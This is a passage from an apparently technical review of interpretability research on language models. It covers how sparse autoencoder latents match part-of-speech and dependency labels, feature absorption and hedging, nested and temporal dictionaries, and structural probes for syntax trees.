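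*Dual Process Learning* (2024) tests parts of speech more directly, in the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models. Researchers replaced words with random tokens and checked whether a probe could still tell which part of speech belonged there. The probe did well early in the models' training but was at chance by the end, even though it could tag ordinary words. By then, the models apparently inferred the part of speech from the token's identity instead of its position in the sentence.

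BERT can pick up the category of a new word from a single example. Kim and Smolensky showed BERT a new token once, in a sentence that made clear whether it was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and trained only the token's embedding. They then tested whether BERT would use the token correctly in other sentences. *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) adapts this experiment and gives evidence that BERT picks up the category by way of known examples. It tests the idea by giving new tokens embeddings from the regions where known members of a category lie.

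The two BERT results suggest that a trained model stores much of a word's category in its embedding. A random token lacks this information, but the new token in Kim and Smolensky's experiment acquires it from one sentence. If Llama works similarly, many part-of-speech latents may respond to classes of words regardless of how a sentence uses them, which would fit the tie between latents and embeddings. The comparison is uncertain because BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, while Llama uses only earlier words.

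These experiments used probes or BERT's predictions, not latents, but the method is easy to adapt. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) describes a check on whether a model has learned that an invented word like "pilked" is a verb. The researchers put it in sentences that call for a verb and in others that call for something else, and compare the average log probabilities:

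$$\Delta = \text{average } \log P(\text{verb sentences}) - \text{average } \log P(\text{other sentences})$$

A positive value means that the model treats the word as a verb. To test a latent, one could compare its activation on the same invented word in "the pilk" and "they pilk". A noun latent that uses context should fire only in the first phrase. The word should have no ending like "-ed", since a latent for the ending would fire regardless of context. The tokenizer will probably split the word, so the choice of which piece to score matters.

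### Dictionaries for untrained models

Another approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on a model that can't have learned any grammar. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with randomly weighted versions of Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared them with the trained models. To score a latent, they had a language model describe it and then use the description to judge whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

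This seems to be because random weights preserve token identity. Each token still has its own fixed vector, so an autoencoder can find latents that detect single tokens. When Heap and colleagues gave tokens a new random vector at every occurrence, scores fell to near chance, even though the rest of the model was trained.

They also measured how widely each latent spreads its activation over different tokens. If $p_i(v)$ is the share of latent $i$'s activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

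$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v) \log p_i(v)$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers were less tied to single tokens. Entropy tended to be lower in the random models and didn't rise this way.

A dictionary for an untrained Llama would therefore probably have latents for "the" and "and", and closed classes might again need only a few latents to reach 95% coverage. Comparing the selected latents with random ones from the same dictionary, as Bondielli and colleagues did, can't rule this out. Repeating the coverage analysis on a model with random weights would show how much of the difference between open and closed classes comes from vocabulary alone.

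In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, dictionaries from a trained model did much better than those from a random one at sparse probing but only slightly better on description scores. *SAEBench* warns that this comparison can mislead, because even ordinary probes usually do worse on random models. The sparse-probing gap may also be smaller for parts of speech than for other properties, because the word alone is such a good clue to the tag. The untrained network in Hewitt and Liang's experiment reached 96.3% on Penn tags, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first layer, though its word embeddings were trained.

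### Latents that depend on a few tokens

Recent evidence suggests that latents with abstract descriptions can also depend on a small vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning latents by taking the 100 latents that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text, for each combination of model, layer and dataset. In 30% to 78% of these latents, depending on the combination, more than half of the latent's total activation fell on its 30 strongest tokens.

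They also inserted a few of a latent's strongest tokens into text that contained no reasoning. In their main experiments, this produced at least a small, statistically significant rise in activation for 45% to 90% of the latents, and a large rise for 23% to 66%. Many of these latents thus seem to detect words typical of reasoning, such as "wait", rather than reasoning itself.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue of size $a$ in one direction and a varied part of overall size $b$, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions:

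$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

With a penalty of $\lambda$ on the sum of the latents' values, the best code shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue survives because it is a single large component. Each varied component has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so most of them are set to zero when $k$ is large. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 varied directions, the cutoff $\lambda/2$ is 0.2 and a varied component is typically about 0.1. The code then keeps 64% of the cue's squared size but about 1% of the varied part's.

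This argument doesn't apply directly to parts of speech. In reasoning, the fixed cue is a word and the behaviour varies. For nouns, the fixed cue may instead be a "noun" direction that the model adds to the activation of every noun, while the words vary. The penalty would then favour a noun latent. The argument also doesn't imply that word latents will disappear, since each word may have a strong direction of its own instead of being spread thinly over many directions.

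Ma and colleagues selected their latents for reasoning, not grammar, so their measurements don't transfer directly to part-of-speech latents. High concentration on a few tokens is unavoidable for closed classes. English has so few common determiners that even a perfect determiner latent would have nearly all its activation on 30 tokens. Concentration would be more informative for nouns, verbs and adjectives, where a latent that tracks the whole category should spread its activation over thousands of words. Inserting tokens doesn't distinguish the category from its words either, because adding a noun to a text also adds an instance of the category. The choice of layer could also matter. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the models, Ma and colleagues found that latents in the middle layers depended less on particular tokens than those in early or late layers, and the main part-of-speech results for Llama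 come from layer 30 of 32.

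## Why a broad category gets divided among latents

Even if a language model adds the same "noun" direction to the activation of every noun, a sparse autoencoder may not give that direction its own latent. Each noun's activation also contains features for the particular word and often for a narrower group, such as city names. Training rewards a dictionary for using few active latents and for making small reconstruction errors, and combining the broad feature with narrower ones can help with either. As a result, the noun latent tends not to activate on some nouns when the dictionary is large, and tends to have other features mixed into it when the dictionary is small.

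### How a noun latent loses the city names

Here "noun" includes proper nouns, which UD tags separately. Suppose the model represents nouns with a direction $\mathbf{n}$ and city names with a direction $\mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{n}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation at "table" is then $\mathbf{n}$, and the activation at "Paris" is $\mathbf{n} + \mathbf{c}$. Because every city name is a noun, researchers call "noun" the parent feature and "city name" the child.

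A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs both activations perfectly but needs two latents for "Paris". In their 2024 paper on first letters, Chanin and colleagues prove that moving some of the parent's direction into the child's latent can lower the dictionary's loss. If $\delta$ is the amount moved, between 0 and 1, the two latents are as follows.

| Latent | Encoder pattern | Decoder direction | Value on "table" | Value on "Paris" |
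|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | $\mathbf{n} - \delta\mathbf{c}$ | $\mathbf{n}$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| City name | $\mathbf{c}$ | $\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{n}$ | 0 | 1 |

The rebuilt activation at "Paris" is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{n} + (\mathbf{c} + \delta\,\mathbf{n}) = \mathbf{n} + \mathbf{c}$$

which is correct for every $\delta$. But the values of the two latents add up to $2 - \delta$, so the sparsity penalty is lowest when $\delta = 1$. The noun latent is then silent on "Paris", and the city latent supplies both directions. This is feature absorption.

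In the proof, the city latent's direction can be longer than one, which isn't possible in many autoencoders. If all directions had length one, the city latent would have to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, which is still penalized less than a total of 2. A TopK dictionary has no penalty on the values, but only a limited number of latents can fire at once, so turning off the noun latent lets another one fire. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK dictionaries too.

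Absorption lowers a latent's recall against treebank labels but does not change its precision. Suppose a text has 1,000 nouns, including 50 city names, 100 names of people and 150 words for dates and times, and the dictionary has a latent for each of these groups. If all three absorb the noun direction, the noun latent stops firing on those 300 words. It still fires only on nouns, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.70. The three narrower latents also have perfect precision for nouns, with recalls of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Covering 95% of the nouns now takes three latents, although the model has a single noun direction.

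Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Their main example is the latent for words beginning with "s" mentioned earlier. It does not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" does. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with s" direction as the main latent is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed its "starts with s" component, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore still using the first letter of "short", even though the latent that seemed to represent that letter did not fire.

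Absorption can also be partial. In one simulation, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the parent feature. When parent and child were both present at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22, compared with 1 when the parent was alone. It did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another simulation, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. If the threshold for firing is above zero, a noun latent that fires this weakly could count as a miss.

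### When the general latent disappears

Feature splitting goes further and removes the general latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that a larger dictionary replaces with separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks. Each new latent's direction includes the shared punctuation direction, which makes a general punctuation latent redundant. Scored against the tag PUNCT, each new latent would have high precision but low recall.

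Splitting doesn't have to follow a grammatical distinction. In one dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words beginning with "l", one for uppercase and one for lowercase. They consider this kind of split fairly harmless, because both latents are easy to find and a probe that uses both works well. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent's top examples still look right.

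Both problems tend to get worse as dictionaries grow. Bussmann and colleagues described an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

Nouns are an extreme case because every noun token is some particular noun, so the general noun feature never occurs without a more specific one. A dictionary with a separate latent for every noun would not need a general noun latent. Real dictionaries have too few latents for that, so a general noun latent should fire mainly on nouns too rare to have their own. If so, its recall over word types should be higher than its ordinary recall over tokens, the reverse of what a latent for a few common nouns would show.

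### How a small dictionary mixes features

A smaller dictionary may not have a latent for city names. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that the noun latent will then include part of the city direction. The squared error in the loss causes this effect, which they call hedging.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 tokens are ordinary nouns, 5 are city names and 75 are neither, and that the dictionary has only one latent. If the latent's direction is exactly $\mathbf{n}$, it reconstructs the ordinary nouns perfectly but misses the whole city component of the five city names, for a total squared error of 5. Tilting the direction slightly towards $\mathbf{c}$ adds a small error on each ordinary noun but removes a larger one on each city name, which lowers the total because errors are squared.

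A blog post that preceded the paper, also called *Feature Hedging*, gives the exact solution for a latent that uses the same direction to encode and decode. Let $r$ be the number of city names for each ordinary noun, and let the latent point along $\mathbf{n} + t\,\mathbf{c}$. In rearranged form, the solution is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1 + 4r^2} - 1}{2r}$$

Here $r$ is 5/20, or 0.25, so $t$ is about 0.24 and the total error falls from 5 to about 3.8. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent autoencoder with the same proportions, the child's share was also about a quarter of the parent's. $t$ is zero only if the child never occurs. If city names were three times as common as all other nouns, $t$ would be about 0.85, and the latent would be close to an even mixture.

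In this example, hedging wouldn't change the noun latent's precision or recall. The latent fires at about 1.2 on "Paris" and 0.97 on "table", but it still fires on all nouns and nothing else. A description based on its strongest examples would be less accurate, because those examples would all be city names.

Precision and recall suffer when the missing feature is merely correlated with nouns. Suppose the feature is "comes right after *the*", which is common for nouns but also occurs with adjectives, as in "the red car". A noun latent that includes some of this feature may fire on "red", which lowers its precision. In the simulations, a strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent this hedging when the correlation was weak, because firing on extra inputs adds to the penalty.

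When a feature is negatively correlated with the one a latent tracks, the latent takes on a negative component of that feature. For example, the ending "-ing" is more typical of verbs than of nouns. A noun latent with a negative "-ing" component would fire more weakly on "building" and "wedding", and might not fire on them at all, which lowers recall. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't help in the simulations, because a negative component never makes a latent fire more often.

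To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features missing from the dictionary, they should lose those parts once the new latents represent those features. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with a copy trained for just as long without added latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. For Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero with 65,536.

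They also added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in links to style sheets and other kinds of files.

A dictionary with plenty of latents can still show hedging if too few are active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that such dictionaries mix correlated features to improve reconstruction, and that most commonly used dictionaries allow too few active latents. Allowing too many also mixes features. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* treats having too few active latents as a form of hedging, since the autoencoder lacks the resources to represent everything separately, as it does when it has too few latents overall. A noun latent in a large dictionary could therefore have gaps from absorption and also contain parts of other features.

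### Nested dictionaries

Shrinking a dictionary to avoid absorption makes hedging worse. Matryoshka autoencoders try to keep general latents in a large dictionary by nesting smaller dictionaries inside it. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the activation rebuilt from only the first $m$ latents, the main part of their loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes, such as 2,048, 6,144 and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the noun latent is among the first 2,048 and the city latent isn't. The first group then has to rebuild "Paris" without the city latent. If the noun latent stays silent, the noun direction is missing from that reconstruction, which adds to the loss.

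Bussmann and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, again using first letters, with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active at a time. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary one. The Matryoshka dictionary also needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the ordinary one. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

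The first group is itself a small dictionary, though, so its latents are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues noticed that absorption gives the noun latent's encoder a negative city component, while hedging gives it a positive one. They therefore gave each group's part of the loss its own weight, $\beta_m$, so that the two effects could cancel. In a simulation with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group produced almost perfect latents.

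This worked less well when the children had different frequencies. With children present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, the best weight, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. Kinds of noun also differ greatly in frequency, so a single weight is unlikely to give a perfectly clean noun latent.

### The test on seven part-of-speech tags

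Chanin and colleagues included parts of speech in their evaluation because such general categories are parents of most other concepts and should be the most affected by absorption and hedging. They trained dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, with an average of 40 latents active. Each group's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger group's. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary dictionary, and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka dictionary. A multiplier of 0.75 gives the smallest group a weight of about 0.32. They trained ten dictionaries from different random starting points for each multiplier.

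The labels came from seven Penn Treebank tags:

- TO, the word "to"
- IN, prepositions and subordinating conjunctions
- DT, determiners
- CC, coordinating conjunctions
- NNS, plural nouns
- PRP, personal pronouns
- POS, the possessive ending, as in "Anna's"

For each tag, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of each word and looked for the single latent that best separated words with the tag from the rest. A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than 0 or 1 on sparse probing, feature splitting, and a test of whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. The researchers plot the part-of-speech scores as a curve but don't discuss them separately from the other probing results.

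The choice of tags limits what this test can show about broad categories. Six of the seven tags are closed classes. TO covers one word and POS covers little more than one ending, so a latent for a single token could match either tag almost perfectly. The seventh, NNS, is an open class, but it covers only plural nouns, most of which end in "-s". Because the researchers used the last token of each word, a latent for that ending might match NNS well without representing nouns.

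The test omits singular nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, whose varied vocabularies give a dictionary the most scope to divide a category. Adjectives and adverbs needed the largest groups in Llama's dictionary, apart from the leftover tag X. Repeating the test with these tags would show whether balancing the groups helps where the problem is likely to be worst.

### Rewarding latents that stay active

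Another way to change how a dictionary divides its features is to use word order. The topic of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the part of speech keeps changing. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to separate latents for meaning from latents for grammar. It reserves the first 20% of a nested dictionary for "high-level" latents and adds a loss that penalises differences in these latents between neighbouring tokens.

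Let $\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level latents at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. One half of the added loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and the other half makes the same comparison in the opposite direction. The loss is small when a token's high-level latents resemble those of the token before it more than those from other texts in the batch. The comparison with other texts matters because latents that never changed at all would otherwise satisfy the loss. The remaining 80% of the latents have no such constraint.

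Bhalla and colleagues trained these dictionaries, with about 16,000 latents each, on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. They then trained probes on the last 20 tokens of exam questions to predict each token's part of speech, as labeled by spaCy, the question it came from, and that question's subject. The probes used 1, 5, 10, 20 or all of the latents. Temporal dictionaries did much better than ordinary and Matryoshka dictionaries at predicting the subject and the question, with little or no loss on parts of speech. The overall pattern was the same on two other sets of texts.

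The separation is less complete than this design suggests. In two-dimensional plots, tokens cluster by subject when plotted with the high-level latents and by part of speech when plotted with the others. But when Bhalla and colleagues probed the two parts of the dictionary separately, part of speech was about equally easy to predict from either. They attribute this to the nested training, in which the high-level latents must reconstruct the activation on their own and would do so less accurately if they left out a feature as widespread as part of speech. In an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary, nearly all the part-of-speech information was in the first group, whereas the temporal loss left it spread across both parts.

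When Bhalla and colleagues tried several training variations on Pythia 160M, using probes with five latents, stronger pressure towards stability weakened the part-of-speech results. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour lowered the score by 0.10, and enlarging the high-level section to half the dictionary lowered it by 0.08. How well a few latents match grammatical labels therefore depends partly on the dictionary's training objective, even for the same language model.

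The temporal loss doesn't seem to reduce absorption. On the first-letter test, the average share of absorption was 0.24 for the temporal dictionary and 0.22 for the Matryoshka one, a small difference compared with the variation between letters. Nesting doesn't prevent splitting either. Bhalla and colleagues searched a public Matryoshka dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and listed more than 50 latents whose automatic descriptions mention the word "the". If those descriptions are right, the dictionary divides this one word among dozens of latents, presumably by context.

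### Whether the absorbing latents are children

The account of absorption so far assumes a strict hierarchy, in which every city name is a noun and the city latent fires only on city names. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption. It treats a latent as the set of tokens on which it fires and compares these sets with one another and with human categories. The analysis covers 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 168,964 tokens from the first-letter test.

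The least active latent that still fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with a given letter rarely matched that letter exactly. These latents tended to fire on tokens with the letter in second place too, and the one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". In one dictionary, the latent for "s" seemed to represent something like "s near the start". It missed 682 tokens that begin with "s", and 306 of those activated a latent for the fragment "st", which also fired on "estanding".

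Zhang and colleagues compared the inputs each absorbing latent fires on with those of the general latent it replaced. In 99.99% of cases, neither set contained the other. They conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two concepts instead of a relation between parent and child. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because an absorbing latent fires exactly where the general latent doesn't fire. Its set can't lie inside the general latent's set, even if the underlying features form a perfect hierarchy. In the example above, the noun latent and the city latent would never fire together.

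A better reason to doubt the hierarchy is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fired didn't begin with the letter. Most absorbing latents represented words or stems, often with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each typically accounted for about 1% of the tokens that the general latent missed, but together they accounted for 50% to 71%.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test parts of speech, but similar overlaps could occur there. A latent for France might fire on both the noun "France" and the adjective "French". If it carried the full noun direction, it would wrongly add that direction to the adjective, but it might carry part of it, as in the simulation where the child sometimes occurred without the parent. The noun latent would then miss some nouns, lowering its recall, and the France latent would have imperfect precision for nouns because it also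 fires on adjectives. This could be one reason the groups of latents selected for different tags fire on so many of the same words.

### What a poor match is evidence of

The first-letter results show that a poor match can come from the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in the same layer of the same language model by changing only how they trained the dictionary. For "short", the model still used the information missing from the general latent. A noun latent with low recall is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a general representation of nouns.

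But these results don't show that the model has a single noun direction. Matryoshka training favors broad latents whether or not the model uses the corresponding categories. A latent for "s near the start" may also reflect how the model groups tokens, in which case a better dictionary would still disagree with the label. In Llama, a probe on the latents identified parts of speech nearly as well as one on the raw activations, so the dictionary keeps most of this information, but the model may still not use a single direction for nouns.

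A check adapted from Chanin and colleagues could separate some of these cases. A researcher would train a probe for nouns on the raw activations and collect the nouns that the probe identifies but the noun latent misses. If the latents that fire on those nouns point partly in the probe's direction, absorption is the likely explanation. If they don't, the model may represent those nouns differently, or the probe may rely on something other than a shared noun feature.

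The original method also switches latents off to confirm that the model uses the absorbed information. Chanin and colleagues could do this only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because by that point the model had already copied the first letter to the position where it makes its prediction. The main part-of-speech results for Llama come from near its last layer, where a similar test might find no effect even if the model had used the information earlier.

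## Dependency relations and syntactic depth

A dependency relation holds between two words, unlike a part of speech, which belongs to one. "They" is a subject in "They buy books" only because of its link to "buy". A latent fires on one token at a time, so researchers have to turn relations into labels for single words before scoring a latent against them. They can do this in several ways, and a latent that scores well under one can score badly under another. Syntactic depth is already a property of a single word, but it is a number rather than a category, so it needs a different scoring method.

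### What a latent could encode about a relation

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use the simplest conversion. Every word except the root has exactly one head, so the name of that link can serve as the word's label, and the root gets a label of its own. Part of their probe is a linear classifier that predicts this label from the word's activation $\mathbf{h}_t$ alone, where $L$ is a trained matrix with a row for each relation:

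$$P(r_t = k) = \frac{\exp\,(L\mathbf{h}_t)_k}{\sum_{j}\exp\,(L\mathbf{h}_t)_j}$$

With multilingual BERT, accuracy on EWT's development set peaked at 86%, around layer 7 of 12. A word's activation therefore contains a lot of information about the word's relation to its head, even when the classifier has no access to the head's activation.

A latent could also respond to the other end of the link or to a larger part of the tree. The table shows some possibilities for "The chef who trained Ana opened a restaurant", ignoring the full stop.

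| What the latent encodes | Where it should fire | Label to take from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Being a subject | chef, who | The word's own relation is subject |
| Taking an object | trained, opened | Another word depends on this one as its object |
| Being in a relative clause | who, trained, Ana | The word is the relative clause's verb or lies below it in the tree |
| Closing a clause | Ana, restaurant | The word is the last one in its clause |

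A latent for verbs that take objects would have a precision of zero if a researcher scored it only against the label "object", because it fires on the verb and the label is on the noun. Researchers looking for relation latents should therefore test for activation on both words in each dependency link.

Many relations also follow closely from the part of speech. A determiner nearly always has the relation "determiner", so a determiner latent would match both labels. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that their probe did well on most relations of function words and less well on relations between clauses. They attribute the success on function words to closed classes whose members have similar activations. Vocabulary affected accuracy on the copula relation, which links "is" to "cheap" in "it is cheap". Accuracy was 85% in English and related languages, where the word is almost always a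 form of "be", and 65% in Japanese, where the words vary more and often have other relations.

Subjects are a better test, because nouns can also be objects or fill other roles. Vigneaux and colleagues, discussed below, used a dependency version of the Penn Treebank whose test portion has 3,991 active subjects, 2,172 direct objects and 5,282 objects of prepositions. A latent that fired on all of these words and no others would have perfect recall for active subjects but a precision of only 0.35. Pronouns raise a different problem, because a latent that fired only on the word "they" would have almost perfect precision for subjects. Testing whether a latent separates subjects from objects, using only nouns, would avoid both problems.

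Word order also limits how well a latent can match dependency labels. "Chef" is the subject in "The chef left" but a possessor that depends on "brother" in "The chef's brother left". A model that reads from left to right has the same activation at "chef" in both, as long as the tokenizer splits off the possessive ending, so a subject latent must be wrong in one of them. The same problem arises for a latent that fires when an object is likely to follow, since "ate" has the same activation in "They ate" and "They ate lunch". Such a latent could forecast objects accurately and still have many false positives. It would be fairer to check whether objects follow more often when it fires strongly than when it fires weakly.

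No published work seems to test individual latents against dependency labels in natural text. Bondielli and colleagues list dependency relations as future work. The nearest evidence comes from probes on raw activations, dictionaries for models of artificial languages, and sentences built on a fixed template.

### How a structural probe recovers a tree

Hewitt and Manning introduced structural probes in 2019. The probe that Chen and Chin used, described earlier, is of this kind. Its matrix $B$ shortens each activation, usually to 64 numbers, and training fits the squared distances between the shortened vectors to the numbers of links in the treebank, $d_T(u,v)$. For a sentence of $n$ words, the loss is

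$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{u,v}\Big|\,d_T(u,v) - \lVert B(\mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_v)\rVert^2\,\Big|$$

A second probe, with its own matrix $C$, does the same for depth, using the squared length of a single projected vector:

$$\lVert C\,\mathbf{h}_u \rVert^2 \approx \text{depth of } u$$

Squaring makes it possible to fit a tree exactly. Suppose that each link in "They buy and sell books" is a step of length one in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. With the root, "buy", at the origin, the words sit at

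$$\text{They} = \mathbf{e}_1, \quad \text{sell} = \mathbf{e}_2, \quad \text{and} = \mathbf{e}_2 + \mathbf{e}_3, \quad \text{books} = \mathbf{e}_4$$

The squared distance between "They" and "and" is $\lVert \mathbf{e}_1 - \mathbf{e}_2 - \mathbf{e}_3 \rVert^2 = 3$, which equals the number of links on the path between them, through "buy" and "sell". The squared length of "and" is 2, which is its depth. Unsquared distances would not add up this way, because two perpendicular steps of length one end only about 1.41 from their starting point.

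Real activations fit this picture only roughly. To turn the probe's distances into a tree, researchers take the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. They then count how many of the treebank's links appear in that tree. The tree's links have no directions or relation names. An extension called the polar probe adds both, and it reads the type of relation from the angle of the difference between two projected words.

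### Which relations the probe recovers

A single score for the whole tree does not show the large differences between relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each relation separately. They trained 64-dimensional probes on Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank, converted to an early form of Stanford Dependencies with 42 relations. The probes recovered 81.5% of all links from BERT-base at its best layer, and between 76% and 79% from four other models, including the left-to-right models GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B.

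The table shows how some of the relations ranked for BERT. Distance is measured in words, so adjacent words are at distance 1. The third column gives the distance within which 90% of a relation's links fall.

| Relation | Example | 90% of links within | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | "as well as" | 1 | Among the best |
| Passive auxiliary | "**was** sold" | 2 | Among the best |
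| Expletive | "**there** is" | 4 | Among the best |
| Adjective on a noun | "**red** car" | 2 | Upper middle |
| Coordinating conjunction | "buy **and** sell" | 11 | Middle |
| Clause as complement | "I think she **left**" | 17 | Middle |
| Relative clause | "the chef who **left**" | 9 | Lower middle |
| Joined item | "buy and **sell**" | 13 | Lower middle |
| Adverbial clause | "left because it **rained**" | 17 | Among the worst |
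| Parataxis | "Hurry: the train **leaves** soon" | 17 | Among the worst |

Frequency doesn't explain the ranking. Adverbial clauses are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries, but the probe recovered the clauses far less often. It recovered objects better than subjects, which tend to be further from their verbs.

Averaged over relations, recovery fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. For many relations, a straight line in the logarithm of the distance $\delta$ describes the fall well:

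$$\text{share of links recovered} \approx a + b \ln \delta$$

The fit was close for negation, copulas and auxiliaries. Complement clauses were an exception, with recovery almost flat over a very wide range of distances. This may be because verbs like "think" and "say" strongly suggest that a clause will follow, so the link may depend less on how near the clause's verb is.

The other main influence was how varied a relation's heads are. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this with a form of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same. If $p(x)$ is the share of a relation's heads that are the word $x$, and $Z_{x,y}$ is the similarity of two words' embeddings, from 0 to 1, then

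$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \sum_y Z_{x,y}\,p(y)$$

Two equally frequent heads with zero similarity give an entropy of 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, the entropy is only about 0.15 bits. In a regression across the 42 relations, each extra bit of entropy was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in recovery. Doubling all of a relation's distances was associated with a drop of about 17 points, assuming natural logarithms. Entropy, distance and the spread of the distances together accounted for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT. The effects had the same direction in all five models.

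Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect of varied heads as a sign that models represent relations less abstractly than a grammar does. They may be right, but the regression compares relations that differ in many other ways, and it measures only what a linear probe finds. The highest scores are not strong evidence for abstraction either, because at least 90% of the links in fixed expressions join neighbouring words, and a rule that linked every word to the next would recover nearly all of them.

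The same probes recovered at most 9% of links in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the relations the probes recovered best in BERT, but among the worst in this model. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that models may learn such relations by detecting short sequences of words. If so, a latent for "as well as" could match the fixed-expression relation perfectly without representing anything more general.

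A probe can also pick the wrong word because it is nearer. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large on generated sentences and on EWT. Adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 once the two words were three apart. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb led the probes to errors. Such sentences would also make a good test for a subject latent, which should fire on "mouse" but not on "cat". How predictable a word was made little difference to the probes.

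A good probe score also doesn't mean that a model uses the syntactic structure the probe recovers. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that models' scores on syntactic probes fail to explain their scores on targeted tests of grammar. It includes a control probe because a model with better activations overall may do well on both the syntactic probes and the grammar tests.

### Why the probe's directions need not be latents

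It might seem that if 64 directions hold a sentence's tree, a dictionary should contain about 64 latents for syntax. But the probe doesn't pick out 64 particular directions. If $R$ is any rotation of the 64-dimensional space, then

$$\lVert R B(\mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_v) \rVert^2 = \lVert B(\mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_v) \rVert^2$$

so the rotated probe gives exactly the same distances. What the probe identifies is a space and a way of measuring distances in it. A latent, on the other hand, has one specific direction, and nothing in the probe's loss favours one direction in the space over another.

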